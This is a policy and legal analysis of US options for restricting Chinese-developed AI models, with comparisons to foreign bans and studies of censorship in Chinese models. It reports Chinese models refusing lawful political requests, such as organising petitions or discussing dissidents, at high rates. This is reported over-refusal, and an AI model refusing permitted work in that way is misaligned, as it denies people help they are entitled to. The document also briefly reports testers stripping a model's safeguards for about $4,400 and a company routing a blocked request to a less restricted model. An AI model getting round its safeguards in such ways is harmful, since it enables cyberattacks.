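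*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, cites three people who said that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped this would discourage the use of such models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan was gaining support or would become a formal rule. Airbnb replied that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models". Reuters had found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

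Such a rule would need a statute behind it, and companies would probably challenge it as compelled speech. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a requirement that meat labels state where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. A year later it struck down a requirement that companies describe products on their websites as not "conflict free" if they could not rule out that the products contained minerals that financed war in central Africa. A plain statement that a help desk runs on Alibaba's Qwen looks more like the meat label, but officials who call the rule's purpose "name and shame" would make it harder to defend.

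Diplomacy may also explain the caution. Reuters noted in The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* that Trump struck a warm tone with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, a day before the House report came out. Other proposals involve no restrictions. In June, CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, proposed that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) covered a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

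### What the executive powers can reach

Putting a laboratory on the Entity List would restrict what people may send to it, such as chips, software and unpublished technical knowledge. The list does not forbid people to buy from a listed company or download what it has published, so Axios was wrong to report that a listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence.

Adding a developer to the Commerce Department's Entity List would not make it illegal to download the developer's models. Commerce listed the developer Zhipu in January 2025. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, an American company, suffered an intrusion and asked an American model to analyse the data, but the model's safeguards blocked the request as hacking. Hugging Face then used Zhipu's GLM 5.2, which it ran on its own machines. Listing would still do some damage, since American firms could no longer freely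 send the developer unpublished fixes, and cautious lawyers might advise clients to stay away altogether.

Just Security called the idea of using export controls on imports "puzzling". It might make sense under one theory, because export law also forbids people to use a controlled item if they know that someone obtained it illegally. Commerce relied on this rule in May 2025 when it warned companies everywhere about Huawei's AI chips. If the department believed that Moonshot had trained K3 on smuggled chips, it might try the same argument about the weights. But the export regulations generally do not apply to software that its owner has published for anyone to take.

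Commerce's supply-chain rules fit better. They rest on a May 2019 executive order that lets the department prohibit transactions in information and communications technology or attach conditions to them. It can do so when a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over the supplier and the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk. Alibaba meets the supplier condition because it is under Chinese jurisdiction, so Commerce would not have to prove that Beijing directs the company. "Transaction" covers installing and using a product as well as buying it, which on its face includes running a downloaded model.

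Commerce has used these rules in two notable cases. In 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States or updating the copies already there, but told existing users that they would face no penalty. That worked because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, whereas model weights keep working. In January 2025 the department restricted Chinese and Russian software in internet-connected cars, but exempted most open-source software. Open-weight models might not qualify, because the exemption required the full source code, but it suggests that Commerce distinguished a supplier's product from code that anyone can inspect.

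A supply-chain rule for models with published weights would mostly have to work through American intermediaries, such as Hugging Face and the cloud companies that offer Qwen to customers. Khawam (2026) makes a similar general point about export controls in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, arguing that once weights are public, controls work only at the right chokepoints. The Commerce Department could order Hugging Face to take down Kimi K3, but it would have much more trouble finding a copy on a company's own server or a renamed copy on a foreign site.

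The broadest power is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which also underlies the supply-chain rules. Once the president declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, the government can block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. Sanctions on Moonshot would stop Americans from paying for its hosted service. The dropped executive order on hosting would probably have needed IEEPA too, since a president cannot impose liability on private companies without a statute.

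It is harder to identify foreign property to block when a model's weights are free. The Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program for concealing cryptocurrency payments, parts of which ran on a public network where nobody could change them, remove them or stop others from using them. In November 2024, a federal appeals court held that those parts were not property and that the Treasury could not block them under the Act. A company with its own copy of Qwen could make a similar argument, because Alibaba cannot recall that copy. The comparison is imperfect, since Alibaba still licenses the weights and a licence is a legal interest. The stricter terms in some newer Chinese licences would strengthen the American government's case.

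Just Security would rather send complaints about stolen technology to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing goods from the country. This may not work for downloads either. In 2015 the appeals court that reviews the commission's decisions held that the commission's power over imported "articles" covers physical things, not digital files sent from abroad.

### The exemption for information

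IEEPA also contains an exception that could block a ban on open weights. The president may not use the Act to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever the format or medium. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs. Congress added the exception in 1988, after the government had used trade embargoes to seize foreign magazines and books, and widened it in 1994. Commerce's supply-chain rules draw on the same Act, so the exception should limit them as well.

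The exemption for informational materials in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) has already led courts to block one ban on Chinese technology. In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against the video app TikTok. The government argued that it was regulating business dealings with a Chinese-owned company and that any effect on videos was incidental. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the restrictions that autumn, finding that they would at least indirectly regulate the exchange of informational materials.

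No court appears to have decided whether model weights qualify for the exemption. One could argue that they do because developers publish them for anyone to read and copy, much as they would a dataset or a technical paper, and because Congress meant the list of formats to be open-ended. The government would reply that Congress was protecting things that inform people, whereas a company downloads Qwen to get work done. Treasury regulations give this reply some support because they exclude certain software exports from the exemption. The reply is stronger for a coding model used inside a company's systems than for a model used mainly to answer people's questions.

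Treasury regulations also generally exclude from the Act's exemption material that does not fully exist at the time of the transaction. Published weights exist in full before anyone downloads them, while a hosted service generates each answer on request. On that reading, the Act gives the president more power over Moonshot's app than over its published weights, although US policymakers are now worried about the weights.

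The exemption limits only what a president may do under IEEPA, so Congress can avoid it by passing a new law, as it did with TikTok in April 2024. A statute like Hawley's would therefore have to satisfy only the Constitution.

### Free speech and model weights

The constitutional argument begins with cases about encryption. In the 1990s the government treated publishing encryption programs online as exporting them and required a licence. Professors who wanted to post their code sued, and in 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Americans also have a right to receive foreign ideas. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. This right matters because Alibaba,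 a foreign company operating abroad, has no First Amendment rights of its own.

One reply is that weights are not much like source code, because programmers can read each other's source code but nobody can read weights for their ideas. Courts have also let the government regulate what code does. In 2001, another appeals court accepted that a program for copying encrypted DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. A judge could similarly accept that weights carry some expression and still allow a rule about security flaws.

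Whether courts upheld a ban would depend heavily on the government's reason for it. When the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, it relied on the danger that China could collect data on 170 million American users, a reason it treated as unrelated to what anyone said on the app. Airbnb's copy of Qwen sends no such data to Alibaba, so a ban on downloaded weights would need other grounds. Security defects could justify a ban if the government proved them. Censorship and political slant would be the riskiest grounds, because a law that bans a model for its political answers discriminates by viewpoint, which courts almost never allow. The government has much more freedom to decide what its own agencies buy, so the No Adversarial AI Act would raise few of these problems.

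### The House committees' joint report

The most detailed case for new restrictions comes from a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee, titled *Beijing's AI Playbook* according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The committees began their investigation in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere. They later added DoorDash, whose co-founder had said that an internal system sends some tasks to Kimi. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the investigators examined where the models came from, how developers had trained them and whether companies had any affordable American alternative.

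They collected documents, written answers and internal evaluations from the three companies. The House Homeland Security Committee says they also received classified briefings, consulted leading AI developers and held closed roundtables with agencies, industry and academics. Leading AI developers compete with cheap Chinese models, so they may have a commercial interest in the findings on distillation and dependence.

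The first of the committees' five findings is that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to trace. Their best example is Composer 2, which Anysphere sold as its own model. The public learned that it was built on a Moonshot model only when an independent developer worked it out. DoorDash had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company counted a use as significant only if it cost at least $5,000 in computing and serving, so its total leaves out smaller trials. The committees also report that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over a year on the leading site for open models. That is weaker evidence about American business, because people worldwide use the site and many downloads never go into a product.

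The second finding attributes the adoption to low prices, easy customisation and near-frontier performance. In the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

The third finding is that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. The committees base this mainly on the September advisory. They say American firms also help, citing a Forbes report that data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese laboratories.

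The fourth finding is that Beijing deliberately uses open weights to make other countries dependent. The committees cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This is decent evidence that parts of the Chinese state want dependence, but weaker evidence of why a particular company publishes its weights.

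The fifth finding concerns growing risk. An American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. The model's safeguards originally blocked about 95 percent of harmful requests, but testers reduced that to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400. The committees also describe breaches at several large South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. These dangers are serious, but they come from attackers who have the weights, and stopping American companies from using the same models would not take the weights away from anyone else.

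The committees make 12 recommendations in five groups, which cover building an American alternative, finding out which models companies run, sharing threat information, punishing illicit extraction and setting lasting rules with allies. The chairmen want the government to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing and to buy their products. They also propose a standard for recording where a model comes from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product. Cursor's customers would have known about Kimi from the start if the product had come with such a list.

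Bot Mutiny and Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, both report that the committees would bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. This goes further than Moolenaar's own bill, which only requires agencies to consider removing such models, but it would not restrict Airbnb's use of them in customer service.

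Existing purchasing law could support most of the federal part, though the committees' wording does not make clear whether a contractor could use Cursor to write software for an agency. The infrastructure part would bind private power companies and hospitals, so it would need either a new statute or a supply-chain rule from the Commerce Department. The companies could challenge such a rule under the exemption for information.

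## What have other governments done, including China's?

Outside the United States, most government action against Chinese-developed models has concerned DeepSeek's hosted service. Italy, Germany and South Korea relied on privacy law, while Australia, Taiwan and the Czech Republic mainly wanted to protect government systems. The Czech government and the Australian state of Victoria also exempted locally run copies of DeepSeek's models, but the American order against the company probably covers such copies.

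### Privacy law: Italy, Germany and South Korea

On 28 January 2025, days after the release of the R1 model, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek's two operating companies how they used personal data. They answered the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, had withdrawn the app from Italian app stores, and did not fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) rejected their argument because people in Italy could still reach the website and existing users could still log in. It found that DeepSeek had explained its use of data poorly, had appointed no representative in the EU, and stored the data in China without the safeguards that the GDPR requires. The Garante ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately.

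The Garante had little means of enforcing its order against a company with no office in Europe. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian business newspaper, reported that the Garante was seeking help from the communications regulator or a special law from parliament. The order has no end date, and it is unclear whether the Garante has since lifted it.

The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google on 27 June 2025 as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under the GDPR, a company can send personal data outside the EU only if the EU has judged the destination's protection adequate or the company supplies its own safeguards. The EU has made no such judgment about China, and DeepSeek did not persuade the commissioner that its safeguards were good enough. In May she had asked the company to withdraw its apps from German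 stores, stop sending personal data to China or meet the legal conditions, and it did none of these.

This notice required the two companies to review the app but did not require them to remove it, and it is unclear what they decided. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* calls the method controversial because it relies on app stores to judge complicated privacy disputes and could leave an app "illegal" in one EU country but available in another.

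DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea in February 2025, at the urging of the country's Personal Information Protection Commission. The commission then found that the company had sent users' data, including their prompts, abroad without proper consent. DeepSeek revised its privacy terms, and the app returned to Korean app stores on 28 April. Several Korean ministries had separately blocked the service on their own computers.

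None of these privacy measures depends on the developer's nationality. They would apply equally to an American company that stored Europeans' data in China, but not to a French company that ran DeepSeek's weights in Paris and kept the prompts there. Developers can also comply with them, whereas they can't change where they were founded. DeepSeek, for example, could change its privacy terms to satisfy the Korean commission.

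### Government systems: Australia, the Czech Republic and Taiwan

Australia banned DeepSeek from federal government systems and devices on 4 February 2025. Stephanie Foster, head of the Department of Home Affairs, said that the company collects a great deal of data and that a foreign government could give it orders about that data, without going through a court, that are contrary to Australian law. According to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*, only agencies with national security or regulatory functions can seek an exemption, which makes the ban stricter than Australia's 2023 restriction on TikTok. Private use remains legal. The order was still listed in the department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* in August 2026.

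Home Affairs minister Tony Burke called the DeepSeek ban "country agnostic". Justin Bassi, who heads the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, questioned this because China's laws compel companies to give data to its intelligence services, in an article on Senator Paterson's page *Home Affairs warns infrastructure companies on DeepSeek dangers*. Bassi has the better argument about this order, since Foster's main reason was the foreign government's power over the company. But Australia also has more general rules. Since 2024, agencies have had to check for foreign ownership, control or influence when they buy any technology, and in October 2025 the department added a general list of prohibited products. Foster, quoted in Cyber Daily, based the list on threats of foreign interference, espionage and sabotage.

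The federal ban covers DeepSeek "products, applications and web services", a phrase that could include downloaded weights. The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline*, issued to follow the federal ban, is clearer. It does not apply to open-source language models that an agency runs on a government system, if the entire codebase is open to inspection and the agency takes suitable precautions.

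The Czech Republic made a similar exception in July 2025. Its cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, gave unusually detailed reasons in its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025). Chinese law requires every organisation to support national intelligence work, and technology manufacturers must report security flaws to a government ministry within two days of finding them. DeepSeek's app stored users' data on Chinese servers and sent some of its data unencrypted. Chinese state hackers had also been attacking a Czech foreign ministry network since 2022. The agency described censorship in DeepSeek's answers too, but said this fell outside its justification for the warning.

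The warning applies to public and private operators of critical infrastructure and other essential systems. They must rate the threat from DeepSeek as high and take suitable security measures, but the warning does not ban DeepSeek's products. A separate government resolution banned them in the state administration and gave agencies 30 days to comply (NÚKIB, 2025). Neither measure covers DeepSeek's open-source models if the full source code is public and the operator runs them locally, with no way for them to contact DeepSeek's servers.

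Read strictly, the Czech and Victorian exceptions might cover none of DeepSeek's models, because those are open-weight rather than open-source. But the Czech text mentions DeepSeek's own open-source models, so its drafters presumably meant the ones people can download. If so, a Czech power company could run R1 on an isolated server without going against the warning. That would make the warning narrower than the House committees' proposal to keep all Chinese-developed models out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The narrower approach fits the evidence about data better, but it does less about anything harmful in the weights.

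NÚKIB's reasoning about Chinese law applies equally to Alibaba and Moonshot, but the warning names only DeepSeek and its affiliates. The agency also argued that its concerns must be objective, because ten quite different countries and territories had acted against DeepSeek by April 2025. Their agreement is fairly weak evidence, since governments share information and follow each other's decisions. NÚKIB relied partly on findings from foreign partners.

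Taiwan came closest to a rule based on nationality. At the end of January 2025, its Ministry of Digital Affairs told government agencies and critical infrastructure operators not to use DeepSeek, describing it as a Chinese product that endangered national information security. The government extended the ban across the public sector a few days later. The ministry relied on 2019 rules that restrict products dangerous to national cybersecurity, and cited the risk that data would leave Taiwan. Premier Cho Jung-tai also mentioned censorship and possible bias in the training data, concerns that could apply to a downloaded model too.

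| Government | Main ground | What the measure covers | Locally run weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Data protection | DeepSeek's app and website | Not covered | No end date; unclear whether lifted |
| Germany (Berlin) | Data protection | The app | Not covered | Notice only; outcome unclear |
| South Korea | Data protection | New downloads of the app | Not covered | Lifted on 28 April 2025 |
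| Australia | Security of government systems | DeepSeek products, applications and web services | Unclear federally; Victoria makes an exception | In force in August 2026 |
| Czech Republic | Security of government systems and critical infrastructure | DeepSeek products, including its programming interface | Exempt | No end date |
| Taiwan | Security of government systems, with the product's Chinese origin as a stated reason | DeepSeek in the public sector | Unclear | No end date announced |

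### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the models themselves, and it applies the same rules wherever the developer is based. It sets duties for anyone who puts a *general-purpose model*, one that can perform many different tasks, on the EU market. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation that regulators can request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
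- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. A developer that releases its weights under a free and open-source licence, with enough information about the model's design and use, does not have to keep the documentation or appoint the representative. It must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary, so Alibaba and the developer of Inkling would have the same basic duties for their open models.

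The Act sets stricter rules for models that could cause large-scale harm, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations is one of them. Providers must test these models for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply whether or not the weights are public. They began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

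A developer cannot exempt a model from these rules just by excluding Europe from its licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a European product becomes responsible for it as the provider. A company that modifies a model heavily enough can also take on a provider's duties.

The Act deals with concerns that an origin rule would miss, such as dangerous abilities in a French or American model. It is less useful against deliberate influence by a foreign state, because a general summary of the training data would probably not reveal such influence. Like the Garante, the Commission could struggle to enforce a decision against a company with no presence in Europe, though it could put pressure on European businesses that distribute the model.

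### How China admits foreign models

China's main rules on generative AI do not ban foreign models, but in practice almost none are available to the public there. The rules, called the Interim Measures, have been in force since August 2023. They apply to services that generate content for people in mainland China, but not to a company that uses a model only internally. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register it with the authorities, which is known as filing. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had filed, including DeepSeek, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

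Filing requires a security assessment and, as Just Security notes, proof that the model meets China's content rules, whether the developer is foreign or domestic. Products that only use a model that has already been filed can follow a lighter procedure. AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, written for companies entering the Chinese market, recommends this procedure to foreign firms. A 2024 technical standard called for providers that build on another company's model to choose one that had already been filed. These rules give foreign companies a strong reason to use a Chinese model.

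In November 2025, Mercedes-Benz's in-car assistant became the first model product from a foreign company to win approval in Beijing, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). But the assistant uses Skylark, a model from Douyin, the Chinese arm of ByteDance.

Apple may have gone further by training a separate model for China. AsiaOne's *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support* (2026), a Reuters story, cites three people who said it had done so. The regulator registered Apple's AI service in July 2026, and according to the story, this would make Apple the first foreign company approved to offer its own model there. In October, China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) reported that the records for a new iPhone listed Apple's model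 alongside two from Alibaba. If these accounts are right, China has allowed at least one model from an American developer. But Apple made it specifically for China with a Chinese partner's help, and it is unclear how much of the service will run on it rather than on Alibaba's Qwen.

Chinese regulation is only part of the reason ChatGPT and Claude are not available in China. OpenAI itself blocked access to its API from China in 2024. Anthropic introduced its own rule based on national origin in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world.

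Chinese state bodies have narrower choices. The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the economic planning agency, say government departments should adopt only filed models for general tasks such as answering questions and drafting documents. Departments may train their own models for specialised work such as law enforcement. County governments should normally use models that higher levels of government provide.

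The guidelines don't require models to be Chinese, but nearly all filed models are. China's Government Procurement Law separately requires public bodies to buy domestic goods and services, with some exceptions. The result is much like the American preference for American AI, though Chinese departments start with fewer foreign models to choose from.

### China's proposed export controls

China also wants to control which AI technology leaves the country. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. In July, regulators were consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about such limits, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). The additions are still in draft, but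 companies must already register certain transfers in advance.

The draft would ban some exports and require licences for others. As 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains, the ban would cover models trained on what China classifies as core national data, as well as AI that generates malicious code. The core technology of a large model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions:

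- training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the EU's threshold;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters, meaning weights;
- its abilities rank among the world's top ten.

The ranking condition is awkward because a model could become subject to controls, or stop being subject to them, when a competitor releases a better one. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the size limit. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is smaller, at 1.6 trillion parameters, but 荣 places it in the top ten.

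The controls would not affect most current foreign use. People abroad could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. Technology made public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt, so Airbnb could keep its existing copies of Qwen. The controls would mainly affect sales and licensing of unpublished technology, changes of corporate control, and the installation of unpublished models on servers abroad. The exemption would not cover ERNIE 5.0, because Baidu has not released its weights.

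The rules for future open-weight models are less certain. The exemption covers what is already public, and AsiaOne reported in October that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that some new releases would still need permission. If so, Beijing could delay or block the next Qwen weights, and foreign companies' dependence on Chinese developers would be a more serious concern than it is under today's rules.

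The Chinese government's way of deciding whether a technology is Chinese also differs from the headquarters tests in many American proposals. Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy the company for at least $2 billion. China's investment security reviewers ordered the parties to cancel the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it had ended the deal. A test based only on headquarters would have classified Manus as Singaporean, but China still claimed authority over the sale.

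## Do models developed in China refuse what the Chinese state censors?

Chinese-developed models often refuse requests about Chinese politics that American models answer. The topics they refuse resemble those that Chinese censors remove from social media, and Chinese law gives developers a strong reason to build in such refusals. But no study has shown that the law causes the refusals, and Chinese models differ so much that a developer's nationality is a poor guide to what a particular model will refuse.

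### What Chinese law requires

The most likely legal cause is Article 4 of the Interim Measures, the 2023 rules under which developers file their AI services with the authorities. The article requires these services to uphold "Core Socialist Values", according to the translation in AGORA, a public database of AI laws (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). They may not produce content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The article also bans terrorist propaganda, obscenity and false information, which many other governments restrict too. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem (for instance, by training the model further) and report it to the authorities.

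A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets out how a company can test a model before filing. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the standard by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the organisations that drafted the standard. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Assessors then ask the model at least 300 from each set. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

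The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, ethnic groups, history and national heroes, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything about China. A separate test uses a bank of at least 2,000 questions and requires at least 90 percent of the sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks, including the political ones in Article 4. These tests give developers a reason to replace some refusals with politically acceptable answers. Because the 90 percent requirement applies to the model's output before other software processes it, developers also have a reason to train the restrictions into the weights.

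The regulator also checks models after release. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites a Carnegie Endowment account of audits that focused on how models answered politically sensitive questions. It also quotes the regulator's report on a 2025 campaign, during which the Chinese company 360 improved its blocking of political and pornographic content.

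The Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, although Pan and Xu describe them as requiring government approval of every Chinese language model before release. A Chinese company might therefore be able to publish an unrestricted model for foreign users only. But the leading developers also serve users in China, and maintaining a separate, unrestricted version for foreigners would probably take time and money.

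### Comparing Chinese and American models

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. Four were Chinese: BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025. The other five were American: two versions of Meta's Llama 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The questions came from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. The researchers asked each question in 100 separate conversations, in both Simplified Chinese and English, but tested Ernie Bot only in Chinese.

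When the researchers asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o never refused. The Chinese models also generally gave shorter answers, with BaiChuan's averaging 172 characters. This difference in length remained after Pan and Xu removed the refusals.

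The results on errors are less clear. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. By this measure, 8 to 22 percent of the Chinese models' answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent of the American models', so the ranges overlap. Some of the errors suggest censorship. Asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model answered that the government manages the internet according to law and did not mention the system that blocks foreign websites. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. That could be deliberate concealment, but a weak model trained on little text about Liu might have made the same mistake.

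Chinese models may also have refused questions for reasons other than censorship rules, such as their developers having less computing power, serving customers with different preferences, or training on different text. To test this, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive topics, which the Chinese government lets people discuss or publicises itself. They checked that information about these topics appeared on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. If the Chinese models were just weaker or more cautious, they should have refused these questions about as often as the more sensitive ones. They refused them much less often, and the gap with the American models shrank.

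This is good evidence that political sensitivity affects the models' answers, but it does not show why. Censors have spent decades removing mentions of particular events from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on what remains would also do worst on the most sensitive questions. Pan and Xu partly addressed this by comparing languages, since gaps in Chinese text should matter less when someone asks in English. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Missing text also explains errors better than refusals, because a model trained on little text about an event may just as easily invent an answer as refuse.

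The timing also suggests that regulation may have increased refusals. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the Measures took effect, and it refused much less than the Chinese models released afterwards. But this is only one model, and the researchers note that its academic origins might explain why it refused less. They warn that their study is observational and covers too little time to show that regulation caused the refusals. Three of their four Chinese models date from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models that companies use now.

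In the study, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. This refusal matters more to ordinary businesses than refusals to discuss dissidents, because some Airbnb guests will ask a support assistant about the Great Wall, while few are likely to ask about Liu Xiaobo.

### The same request in different countries

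Liu and colleagues gave each model requests that differed only in where the events took place, which avoided some of the problems of comparing models from different countries.

The experiment used 216 political requests on 18 topics, such as minimum wages, election procedures and rules on online speech. In each request, an ordinary citizen asked for help with a lawful, nonviolent activity. One version set the activity in Guangzhou and Wuhan, another in Lyon and Marseille, and a third in the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale. Only the places and the name of the government differed between versions.

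The four main Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the requests about China, 24.0 percent of those about foreign countries and 28.5 percent of those about fictional places. After adjusting for other features of the requests, the researchers estimated the difference between China and foreign countries at about 62 percentage points. Kimi, for instance, gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers asked about Chinese cities instead, it refused and directed the user to official channels.

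General caution or lack of skill cannot explain the gap, because the same model is tested on both countries. A generally cautious model would refuse to help with the petition in both, and a model that lacked the skill to plan one would fail in both. The developer and training are the same too, so they can explain the gap only if they make the model treat China differently. The fictional towns also show that naming a place does not trigger the refusals.

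The experiment can't show why the models treat China differently. Developers may have restricted them to satisfy regulators, or the models may have learned the pattern from text about protest in China. Safety training on other subjects may also have affected their responses to these requests.

The foreign countries in the experiment were all democracies, so a model might instead be reluctant to help organise a protest in any country where protesters risk arrest. The four American models give this idea some support, because they refused 22.9 percent of the requests about China and none of those about foreign countries, and Chinese censorship law is unlikely to be the reason. The gap between the two refusal rates was nearly three times as large among the Chinese models, so the American result does not fully explain it. Repeating the experiment with Russia or Vietnam would help to separate sensitivity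 about China from caution about authoritarian countries.

### Criticism and collective action

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models follow a known pattern in Chinese censorship. In 2013, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that Chinese social media censors often left harsh criticism of the government alone but removed posts that could help people act together. If a model follows this pattern, it should refuse to help organise a rally more often than it refuses to help write a critical essay, even when the rally supports the government.

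Half of the requests asked for help organising other people, through petitions, strikes, boycotts and similar activities. The other half asked for help with a piece of writing by one person. Within each half, some requests supported a government policy and others opposed it.

The Chinese models refused 59.7 percent of the organising requests and 32.6 percent of the writing requests, a difference of about 27 points. The refusal rate was 15 points higher for requests that opposed the government than for those that supported it. Even when the user wanted to support the government, the models refused 53.7 percent of organising requests, compared with 23.6 percent of writing requests. Protecting the government from criticism is therefore unlikely to explain all of these refusals.

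Some of this may reflect a tendency to refuse help with organising in general. For requests about nonpolitical events, such as a charity book drive for a library, the refusal rate was 8 points higher for the organising versions than for the solo ones. That is much smaller than the political effect, but the nonpolitical comparison used only 12 requests, and the evidence that the two effects differ weakens when the statistics allow for there being only four Chinese models.

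The models also refused more than this theory of censorship predicts. They turned down about 42 percent of the requests for help writing criticism of the government that did not try to organise anyone. This was not because they mistook criticism for organising. When the researchers asked the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four always did so, and those three recognised 95 percent of the critical writing requests as not organising anyone. The fourth, ByteDance's Doubao, often refused even to classify requests about political organising in China.

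A developer may find it safer to restrict its model too much than too little, because the regulator can punish the developer for a forbidden answer. The national standard's limit on refusals should discourage this, but a company that chooses its own test questions can avoid many of the hard cases.

Two AI systems judged whether each response was a refusal, which is a possible weakness. But people who checked 480 of the responses without seeing the AI systems' labels largely agreed with those labels, and they found a similar gap in refusals between requests about China and those about foreign countries.

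### Why the overall gap is unstable

The same researchers also compared Chinese and American models directly, with a much weaker result. They matched 58 harmful political requests, such as asking for help to rig an election or plan a military coup, with 58 nonpolitical requests of similar severity. The Chinese models refused 88.8 percent of the political requests and all the nonpolitical ones. The American models refused 64.7 percent of the political requests and 94.3 percent of the nonpolitical ones. The gap between the countries was 24.1 percentage points for political requests and 5.7 for nonpolitical ones, a difference of 18.4 points.

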